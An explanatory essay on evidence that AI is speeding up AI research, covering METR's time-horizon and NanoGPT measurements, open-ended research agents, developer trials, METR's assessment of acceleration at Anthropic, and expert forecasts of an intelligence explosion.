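In practice, agents seem to manage only tasks much shorter than a week. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October, agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks inside OpenAI that would take a person two to four hours. Naam takes results like this as proof that METR's chart badly overstates what AI can do, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

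The two measurements define a task's length differently, though. METR times people who are new to a task, and an employee who already knew the code might finish a "week-long" task much sooner. METR's tasks also come with clear instructions and a program to mark the answer, while real work often depends on past conversations and unwritten knowledge. So a horizon of a week doesn't mean that AI can replace an employee for a week. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, goes further and argues that we can learn almost nothing from the benchmark about whether AI will soon replace many workers, partly because its tasks are so artificial. That seems too strong, since the success rate on OpenAI's real tasks has also been rising fast, from 23% in March.

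### Who sets the NanoGPT records

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, a series of 82 records cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes, and AI agents set only four of those records.

The contest is a useful test of whether progress comes from breakthroughs. METR classified the first 77 records and attributed about 21-fold of the 31-fold speed-up to shallow or moderately original changes, such as upgrading a software library. But people also found deeper ideas throughout, and one of these, the Muon optimiser, is now used to train much larger models.

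In July 2026, METR measured how much agents could speed up training by themselves. It started six models from a record training time of about 86 seconds, set in March, and let each spend up to $10,000 on model fees and chips. The apparent progress by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 was random variation. Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%.

METR estimated from interviews with leading contributors that people need about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 of labour, to find each 1% improvement. Opus 4.8 was at least as cost-effective as a person up to a budget of about $3,300, beyond which people did better. This break-even point is very uncertain, and would rise to $14,400 if people needed $10,000 for each 1%. METR's agents also used their chips inefficiently, though METR doubts that a better set-up would increase the total speed-up much.

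The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the agents' ideas were worth accepting but described the changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs". GPT-5.5 tried about 650 versions, largely different combinations of the same few settings. It also studied its training logs and found a better way to load data, which was the idea the maintainer liked best. The agents improved a program that people had already optimised for two years, but they soon ran short of ideas, as agents had on RE-Bench.

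### Research without a score

In all these tests, someone other than the agent decided what counted as success. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the agent has to decide. They took the main research questions from two unpublished papers, so that an agent couldn't find the answers online. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model that works on tables of data is given data unlike its training data. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra money for chips to write a paper good enough for a leading conference. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results.

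Both papers were clear rejections, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did much better at the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a survey question beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The agents' initial ideas were also sensible and similar to those the human authors had started with.

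The agents had trouble when they had to judge those ideas. On the persona project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. On the other project, the agent rejected six approaches in the first 14 hours, mostly after small tests on artificial data. It had about 110 hours left but spent them on a paper arguing that no approach of this kind would work. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called the conclusion "a huge leap". Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

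The agents also had AI reviewers. The agent's own reviewer found many of the faults that the human graders later found, and it never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Kirgis and colleagues see some potential in this, because developers could use a reliable AI reviewer to reward good research during training, much as they use proof checkers in mathematics. But nobody knows whether this reviewer was reliable, because it saw only bad papers and might have rejected good ones too.

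The study covered only two papers, and the graders knew that AI had written them. Some of the researchers disclosed that they were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. The team repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw much the same failures, but couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, whose abilities in frontier AI research Anthropic had deliberately limited. The study is good evidence that capable agents can fail at research for reasons other than engineering, but weak evidence about how long such failures will continue.

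METR's November tests suggest that the weakness persisted. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Automated research systems have nevertheless written papers that passed human review. The best known is the AI Scientist, built by the Japanese company Sakana AI and described in Nature in March 2026. It generates an idea, runs the experiments and writes the paper. In 2025, Sakana submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at a machine-learning conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and Sakana then withdrew it, as agreed in advance.

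A workshop is easier to get into than a main conference, and acceptance depends heavily on luck even at top conferences. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. If a weak paper has a one in five chance of acceptance, someone who submits three such papers has almost an even chance of getting at least one accepted. The AI Scientist shows that AI can produce a complete paper that reviewers find acceptable, but not that it can do so reliably or that the paper adds much to the field.

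Kirgis and colleagues also mention experiments in which agents did better than people. In Anthropic's automated weak-to-strong researcher, from April 2026, several agents worked in parallel on how to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one, a small-scale version of the safety problem of how people could supervise AI more capable than they are. The agents did better than people, though the human comparison was limited. Prime Intellect, an AI company, reported that its agents used a large-scale automated search to beat its human baseline on NanoGPT.

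These successes are compatible with the rejection of the two papers. Anthropic's agents could measure how well each training method worked and keep the best. Agents that can do this thousands of times don't need much judgement about any single attempt. They have no comparable score to improve when they must decide whether a failed experiment rules out an idea or whether a question is worth answering.

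How much this matters for an intelligence explosion depends on what share of AI development resembles the scored tasks, and nobody has measured that share well. If most progress comes from work such as improving training data, agents could greatly speed up progress while people still chose the questions. If progress depends more on new ideas like the transformer, agents' poor judgement about which ideas to pursue would be a serious bottleneck.

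### Whether AI makes developers faster

METR's 2025 trial tested developers using AI, rather than AI alone. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. They took 19% longer when AI was allowed. They had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved about 20%.

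The slowdown was found with early-2025 tools and people working on code they knew extremely well, so it is weak evidence about AI research in late 2026. That these people misjudged their own speed is a more lasting reason for caution, because many estimates of how much AI helps researchers come from asking the researchers themselves.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a follow-up with newer tools that found signs of a material speed-up, but METR no longer trusts the method. Some developers refused to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the study, because they expected AI to speed up the work and didn't want to risk having to do it without AI. Suppose AI halves the time for half of a developer's tasks and doesn't affect the rest. If the developer keeps all the tasks that AI speeds up out of the trial, the trial will show no benefit. METR therefore thinks the true speed-up was probably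 larger than its data showed.

Timing the work has also become harder. Many developers now run several agents at once, so a task might take an hour from start to finish but need only ten minutes of the developer's attention. A trial that counts the full hour will miss most of the benefit, but counting only the ten minutes may leave out time the developer later spends checking the results.

Even a trial that solved these problems would measure how fast individual developers work, not how fast a laboratory makes progress. If every researcher in a laboratory could prepare experiments twice as fast, they would still have to share the same chips to run them. A randomised trial of whole laboratories would need some of them to stop using AI for months, and no leading laboratory is likely to agree to that.

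## What has been observed inside AI companies

Without such a trial, the next best test is to compare a laboratory's progress now with its progress when AI was little help. Outsiders can't do this well from public releases, because companies use new models internally before releasing them and never release some of them. In 2026 Anthropic let METR examine its internal records, and METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on November 5.

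### What METR measured

METR's staff worked on the assessment from August 12 to October 29, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They saw test scores for unreleased models and figures on training compute, headcount and the use of AI, and held about 15 interviews with employees. They did not try the unreleased models themselves.

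The main measurement is METR's analysis of how fast the scores of successive Claude models rose on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It included three unreleased models whose training finished between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had therefore made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at its earlier rate.

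The interval is narrower than the real uncertainty because it covers only the error in each model's score (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR also had to assume how difficulty is distributed across benchmark tasks, which matters because scores leap on a benchmark with many tasks of similar difficulty when a model becomes just good enough to do them. Under other assumptions, most of which fitted the data about equally well, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

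METR's overall judgement also drew on evidence it could not publish. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clear instructions and a result that someone can grade. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

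METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the obvious alternative explanation, did not cause the acceleration. It had figures for the compute that Anthropic used in each kind of training.

Training compute may still have grown at its old rate. If so, the contribution from other sources of progress, such as better algorithms and data, must have more than doubled. Suppose half of Anthropic's earlier progress came from compute, as Davidson and Houlden assume for AI in general. If the old pace was 1 and today's is 1.9, compute still contributes 0.5, so the contribution from everything else must have nearly tripled, from 0.5 to 1.4.

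METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If that guess and METR's 1.9 estimate are both right, progress without AI's extra help would be about 1.2 times the old rate, and that help makes it about 1.6 times faster again, which is less than a doubling.

Researchers at Anthropic said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI's help they now try far more. Rodriguez points out in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the timing also fits, since progress sped up around the time Claude became able to write code on its own for hours.

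But METR also thinks that factors other than AI played a large role in late 2025, which makes the timing weaker evidence than it looks. One researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. For METR's account to be right, AI's contribution must have grown while the effect of those other factors faded. That is plausible, since a burst of hiring or a single discovery probably wouldn't keep progress fast for a whole year. Still, Anthropic's staff disagree about how much of the speed-up comes from AI, and outsiders can't see some of the evidence METR used.

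In October, AI was mostly helping people do research rather than doing it alone. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. But researchers reported "signs of life", early hints that such contributions might come soon.

### Doubts about the estimate

When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4 times the earlier rate. Anthropic may have been unusually slow before October 2025 and then partly caught up with its rivals. Alternatively, other companies may have tuned their earlier models more closely to the benchmarks, which would make Anthropic's real progress look smaller by comparison.

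According to Rodriguez, Toby Ord also gets 1.4, but for a different reason. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and larger runs usually bring a one-off jump. If Mythos's gain was a one-off jump, later models should have improved at the old rate from a higher starting point. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* raised the same possibility about Mythos Preview, citing leaked information that it belonged to a new tier of larger models.

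Ord's objection is compatible with METR's finding about training compute, because one unusually large run can lift one model above the trend without changing the long-run growth of compute. The best evidence against the objection is that METR considered a lasting change more likely in light of the newer, unreleased models. However, three models finished within a few months of one another are a small sample for establishing a new trend. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied to Ord that test scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, but only the part of its reasoning that Anthropic had not redacted. That seems true, but it means readers have to rely on evidence they can't examine.

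The index is also built from tasks that are easy to check, and AI is weakest at research that needs judgement. Models could therefore have improved twice as fast on benchmarks without improving twice as fast at choosing what to investigate. The index can also understate progress. Rodriguez reports METR's observation that AI's scores on mathematics benchmarks were not rising much faster than before, even as models began to solve famous open problems. Once a model answers nearly every question in a benchmark correctly, its score has almost no room to rise, and METR notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly close to that point.

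### Twelve times as productive

Anthropic's employees report much larger gains than METR does. In informal emoji polls on the company's Slack, they said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work in October, on average. That was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people answered them with little thought and because speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

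A twelvefold speedup on some tasks can mean a twofold speedup overall. If AI made people 12 times faster at 55% of the work and didn't help with the rest, the whole job would take half as long.

People may also be doing more work of lower value. Someone who runs twelve experiments in the time one used to take may honestly report a twelvefold gain, even if eleven of them were not worth running before. In a separate survey, METR (2026) asked people how much AI had changed the speed and the value of their work. The median answer was a factor of 3 for speed but only 1.4 to 2 for value, depending on how METR asked.

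Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains what even Anthropic's earlier fourfold figure would mean if taken literally. AI would have to be as useful as making every technical employee four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. The author thought this very unlikely, and would have expected powerful AI much sooner if it were true.

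### What the companies report about their own work

In June, Anthropic published its own measurements in *When AI builds itself*. The amount of code each engineer contributed stayed roughly constant from 2021 to 2024, then began to rise in 2025, when Claude started running code as well as suggesting it. By the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code instead of its quality.

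Claude was by then writing over 80% of the code Anthropic merged, according to Tom's Hardware. In May it succeeded on 76% of the hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic asks each new model to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

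The size of the last figure depends on how much room for improvement the original code had. Claude Opus 4.8 gained only about 1.5% on the NanoGPT program, which was already heavily optimised. A company's real training code probably falls between the two in how optimised it is, since engineers have worked hard on it but keep having to change it for new models.

Anthropic's most informative figure is probably the rise in the share of R&D work that Claude completes with only high-level supervision, from 1% to 26%. The share of code that AI writes is a poor indicator of who is directing the work, because an engineer may plan a change, have Claude write all of it and then debug it themselves.

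If the 26% took no human time and people did the rest as slowly as before, they would finish everything about 1.35 times as fast. Much of any larger speed-up must come from AI helping with work that people still direct, which agrees with what researchers told METR. The share's rapid rise matters more than its current level, because each equal increase has a larger effect than the one before. Going from 26% to 52% would raise the speed-up from 1.35 to about 2.1 times, and going from 52% to 78% would raise it to about 4.5 times.

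OpenAI has published more detail about where its models fall short. For example, its agents still failed two-to-four-hour research tasks more than half the time. Naam adds that the results look worse if the systems must succeed 80% of the time. By that standard, the length of the tasks OpenAI's systems could manage grew much more slowly between June and October than well-known forecasts had implied. He says that data from inside Google also show AI struggling with messy work, and complains that Anthropic has published nothing as detailed.

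The failures of OpenAI's models are consistent with Anthropic's 26%. Models that fail at many ordinary tasks can still automate a quarter of a company's work if staff hand over the parts that suit AI best. But the failures suggest that the next quarter will be harder to automate.

### Whose interest the numbers serve

Anthropic was preparing to go public during METR's assessment, and investors might pay more for a company whose products help build better ones. *When AI builds itself* appeared days after Anthropic first filed to go public, and Tom's Hardware pointed out that nobody had audited the figures in it.

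Anthropic also had a reason to report a smaller speed-up. Its safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI-assisted research doubles the pace of progress, and the company plans to have better protection against theft and closer monitoring of its own AI development by then. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic described AI as making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the company was less sure in the private version and allowed that the true figure might be above 2. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators.

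METR said openly that Anthropic's public report understated the acceleration overall, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's reviewers agreed in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but they thought those models might already have crossed the threshold.

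In May, METR (2026) had already found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. One problem was that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion because of evidence that had come out since the report.

This record makes it unlikely that METR simply repeated what Anthropic wanted people to hear. METR took no payment for the assessment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models. But METR depends on Anthropic's goodwill, and acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions. One team member had also turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

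Anthropic also redacted from public view most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing what caused the speed-up would help other companies go faster. His reason is sensible if METR is right about the acceleration, though it is also convenient for a company with trade secrets.

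Outside access therefore gives us good reason to believe that Anthropic did not invent the acceleration or choose only the most flattering figures. But it does not let other researchers check METR's reasoning for mistakes, as they normally would with a surprising result.

McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks. On November 10, the company announced in a stock-market filing that it had met its threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the filing based this on the overall rate of progress and on expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. Both statements can be true, but the announcement adds little to METR's measurements because it is partly a forecast.

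### Why a doubling is not yet an explosion

If METR is right, Anthropic now makes as much progress in one year as it used to make in two. Whether this leads to an intelligence explosion depends on how much each advance of that size speeds up the next.

If AI speeds up research only once, every block takes 12 months. If each block brings a further speed-up that is smaller than the last, such as 50%, then 25%, then 12.5%, the blocks get shorter until they level off at about five months. If each block doubles the speed again, the time per block keeps halving.

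| Block of two years' earlier progress | One boost only | Shrinking speed-ups | Speed doubles each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 12 months | 8 months | 6 months |
| Third | 12 months | 6.4 months | 3 months |
| Fourth | 12 months | 5.7 months | 1.5 months |

Only the last case is a runaway loop. If the speed-ups shrink, AI would still compress two years of progress into about five months. That arguably meets Chan and colleagues' definition of an intelligence explosion, but the acceleration would then stop.

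All three cases look the same for the first 12 months, roughly the period METR measured, so we can't tell from its main estimate which one we are in.

The pace of progress has nearly doubled before. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reinforcement learning and reasoning models. That acceleration did not set off a runaway loop. If most of the recent acceleration comes from AI, as METR believes, there is more reason to expect further gains this time, because better models should be more help in building the next ones. But that help would have to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding improvements. If it didn't, Anthropic's growing supply of chips could hide the shortfall.

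METR saw some signs that the acceleration might continue. Some growth rates had recently risen further, and it found no shortage of compute, data or ideas serious enough to stop progress in the next 12 months. METR was not confident in this finding, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes the lack of clear bottlenecks as a reason to think full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away. That goes further than the evidence, because nobody has yet measured how much the latest models speed up work on their successors.

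Anthropic's index score over the next year should help to settle the matter. If the company's pace has doubled only once, the score should take until about October 2027 to rise as much as it did in the year to October 2026. If the pace keeps increasing through shrinking speed-ups of the size in the table, the score would get there by about June 2027. If the pace doubles again, it would get there by April.

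## What experts expect, and how their dates have fared

Within weeks of METR's report on Anthropic, some well-known forecasters moved their dates for automated AI research forward to 2027. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) collected warnings from these forecasters and noted that they belong to a small circle whose premises other people strongly dispute. The same report prompted many of their forecasts, so those forecasts are not independent. Large surveys of AI researchers still give dates decades away.

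### Whether researchers expect an explosion

Few researchers reject the idea of an intelligence explosion outright. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Eleven were current or former staff of leading AI companies and nine came from universities. The interviewers asked them whether AI would automate AI research, whether an intelligence explosion would follow, and which milestones would show that one was coming.

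Only two of the 25 interviewees clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, and 20 named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. But 16 gave technical reasons to doubt explosive growth. Limited compute came up in 11 interviews and limited data in five.

Researchers at the companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through steady improvement, while university researchers more often saw major obstacles that would take new ideas to overcome. Each side had an explanation for the other's view. Company researchers said they had watched one argument against rapid progress after another turn out false. University researchers described a culture that rewards criticism, in which someone who raises the subject risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Sceptics said that companies have investors to impress, and some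 company researchers admitted that strong believers are more likely to join the companies.

The interviews are better evidence of why researchers disagree than of how many hold each view. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and interviewed 25. They found seven of the 25 through papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, and ten through recommendations and professional contacts. People who take recursive self-improvement seriously were probably more likely to be included.

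AI Impacts has surveyed a much larger group four times since 2016. The 2023 round, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues), covered 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Some of them assessed an argument that if AI did nearly all research and development, the feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. The median respondent gave the argument about an even chance of being broadly correct, the same as in 2016 and 2022.

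Researchers also estimated what would follow once machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median researcher gave a 20% chance that global technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years, and an 80% chance within 30 years. The median chance of AI vastly better than people at every profession was 10% within two years and 60% within 30. So the typical researcher considered an explosion a serious possibility but expected a slower change.

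These answers are weaker evidence against an explosion than they seem. AI could take over AI research well before it could do every human task, and the researchers were not asked how fast AI itself would improve from that earlier point.

### How the wording changes the date

The dates in the 2023 survey also depended heavily on the question. One group of researchers estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and gave an even chance of this by 2047. Another group estimated when machines could do the same for every occupation, and gave an even chance by 2116. The two dates should be close, since an occupation consists of tasks.

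Grace and colleagues do not know why the gap is so large. The second group had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and named a job they expected to be among the last automated. That may have made them think harder about difficult cases.

A smaller change in the question's wording also made a big difference to the forecasts. Half the researchers gave the year by which an event would reach a given probability, and the other half gave its probability by a given year. Their answers implied an even chance of machines that could do every task within 17 years under the first wording and within 34 under the second.

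Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a newer panel's forecasts about artificial general intelligence (AGI), made in April and May 2026. AGI is a loose term for AI that can do most things people can, but these forecasts used a demanding definition. A commercial system had to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. Most of the panel also had to agree that such a system existed.

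The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100 and, if it did, even odds that it would happen by 2050. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore about 40%, and it reaches 50% in the late 2050s. The superforecasters, generalists with strong forecasting records, gave even odds by 2047 on the same condition.

An earlier question to this panel caused worse confusion. The institute reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI would compress years of research into days or weeks. According to the forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025), the experts had instead predicted what percentage of panellists would choose that scenario in 2030 as the best description of events. An expert who was certain that progress would be moderate would therefore have answered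 25% if they expected a quarter of the panel to call it rapid.

### Dated forecasts in 2026

Forecasts about AI research alone give much earlier dates. In *Automating AI Research*, Jack Clark gives a chance of over 60% that an AI system will be able to build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, but he says he drew mainly on public evidence, such as the rapid rise in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. He argues that most AI research is engineering, in which researchers make a system larger, see what breaks and fix it. AI could therefore automate much of the work without radical new ideas, though progress would be slower than with them.

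Clark wrote that no AI had produced a more impressive flash of insight in the ten years since AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol, and he counted this slightly against his view. The mathematical results of the summer and autumn came after he wrote this, and they weaken the objection.

OpenAI aimed to have an AI "research intern" by September 2026, as Clark notes, and a full automated researcher by March 2028. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might completely fail to meet the second target, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră*. Targets are weaker evidence than forecasts with stated probabilities, because they show what a company is working towards and may also help it raise money.

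The most detailed forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, a small research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In April 2025 the group published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates coding and then AI research, and an intelligence explosion follows within the year. The group now forecasts three separate milestones:

- An automated coder is AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
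- A superhuman AI researcher is AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.
- A top-expert-dominating AI is better than the best human experts at virtually every mental task.

In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead each gave a median date for the automated coder in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Lifland's was January 2030, Kokotajlo's was November 2027 and Halstead's was January 2029. Their ranges were much wider than the gaps between these dates. Lifland gave a 10% chance that the automated coder would arrive by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070.

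Three months later, all the forecasters in the group thought the superhuman AI researcher, a harder milestone, would probably arrive in 2027. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be better than top experts at nearly everything before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

METR's report was the main reason for the change. Lifland and colleagues used it to calculate that AI was already speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. Even Kokotajlo's version of the August model, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speedup by November. When they kept only the simulations that matched this speedup, the median date for a superhuman researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

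Keeping only the simulations that fit a surprising measurement is reasonable if the measurement is right. But METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up of only 1.3 times, and in that case AI's share would have been far less surprising given the model's predictions. Any doubt about METR's estimate therefore applies to the November dates too. Those dates also rely on a model that had just failed badly, and its makers were still unsure why.

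Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts the report as evidence about automating AI research, but not about what comes afterwards. An automated researcher might still lack the data to master other fields, and METR did not investigate that. He also thinks that more computing power for experiments probably caused some of Anthropic's acceleration. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, though he would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028.

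These forecasts expect advanced AI much sooner than the panel does. Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance that AI will outdo top experts by the end of 2027. The panel's median answers imply only about a 20% chance that AI will outdo most professionals, a lower bar, by 2039. The panel required a commercial product at a limited price, and it answered before METR's report and most of the mathematical results, but those differences can hardly explain the whole gap.

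Track records do not yet show whom to believe. Epoch AI compared people who expected human-level AI by 2030 with people who expected it later, and found that both groups had predicted AI progress in 2025 about equally well. Those who expected it later did slightly better, but the difference could easily have been chance. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has argued that human-level AI is several decades away. Someone like him can agree with Lifland about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree about how much AI with those scores will change the world.

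### Too early, then too late

Early forecasts gave dates that were much too soon. In *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), Herbert Simon wrote that within twenty years, or by 1985, machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do. Simon's date for chess and Good's dates were also too soon.

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI and found that more than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction. A date about twenty years away is close enough to interest people, but far enough off that the forecaster may never have to answer for it. Experts' dates were much like those of non-experts, and recent predictions were much like old ones that had failed.

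Some surveys still give dates in that range. Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) found that experts in 2012 and 2013 gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence around 2040 to 2050. The newest AI Impacts survey, from December 2024, gave a surprisingly similar date of 2042, then 18 years away, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The two surveys had different respondents and used different definitions, so their agreement may be partly luck.

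AI Impacts has kept its main questions largely the same, so changes between its own surveys are more informative. The table shows the year by which researchers thought each event had a 50% chance of happening.

| Survey | Machines can do every task | Machines can do every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

Between 2016 and 2024, the expected wait for machines that could do every task fell from 45 years to 18. If the forecast date had not changed, the wait would have fallen only to 37 years. Forecasters who use all the available evidence should move their dates later about as often as earlier, so repeated shifts in one direction suggest they have been reacting too slowly to new evidence. But there are only three revisions here, and the forecast date for automating every occupation moved 28 years later before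 it moved earlier.

Even the December 2024 answers came before AI won gold at the Mathematical Olympiad or solved any famous open problem, and AI Impacts published them only in September 2026. Portfolio adds that the sample probably includes too few researchers from the leading companies, because those companies now publish less.

Recent forecasts of particular abilities have often given dates that were too late, as they did for competition mathematics. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, researchers gave 33 of the 39 tasks at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years. The other six included proving publishable theorems and solving a Millennium Prize problem, and AI had done both within three years. In spring 2026, the median forecast from the Forecasting Research Institute's experts was that AI would be able to complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by the end of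 the year. METR measured 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview before the survey had closed.

Forecasts from inside the companies have also been too cautious. In 2025, one company researcher told Field and colleagues that AI's time horizon would reach 40 hours after about five more doublings of four months each, which implied spring 2027. GPT-6 Astra reached about 40 hours by November 2026, although METR had changed its tasks by then.

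Some recent forecasts have also erred in the other direction. Researchers later moved their dates back for 15 of 18 tasks that AI Impacts asked about in 2016. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario. They later raised that figure to 75%.

The AI Futures Project's dates moved later and then earlier within a year. By the start of 2026, its forecasters had moved their date for fully automated coding from 2027 to the early 2030s and put superintelligence at 2034, according to HotNews.ro. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and in November the whole group returned to 2027.

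Its estimate of how much AI was helping researchers changed even more. Earlier in 2026, that help was only 17% of what *AI 2027* had predicted for the time, according to figures quoted by Second Thoughts. By November, Lifland and colleagues thought the help was five months ahead of the scenario. Either AI became far more useful in a few months or at least one of the estimates was badly wrong.

Changing a forecast when new evidence arrives is better than defending an old one. But dates that move by several years in a few months are a poor basis for any plan that depends on the year. They are more useful as a range, which now includes both 2027 and the second half of the century. The most useful forecasts are short-term ones about something measurable, because people can soon check them and learn which way they err.

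### What must be achieved

Experts agree more about what AI still has to do than about when it will do it. Seventeen of the 25 researchers Field and colleagues interviewed described a similar path, in which AI first helps with programming, then takes over parts of research, and finally runs whole projects. Fifteen distinguished between carrying out research and deciding what to research, and many of them expected deciding to be harder. Agents' failures on open-ended research have since supported that view.

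The same researchers disagreed, however, over whether AI would learn to choose good ideas through steady improvement or only after a conceptual breakthrough. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports a similar division in an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers by the technology site Cybernews. About 52% thought human-level AI would need a fundamental breakthrough, 19% thought current methods were enough, and 26% thought they might be.

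Yet 66% of those polled thought such AI already existed or would arrive within five years. The two groups must overlap, so at least 18% of the researchers thought that human-level AI needed a breakthrough and was also no more than five years away. The poll was small, but it suggests that "needs a new idea" should not be taken to mean "far off".

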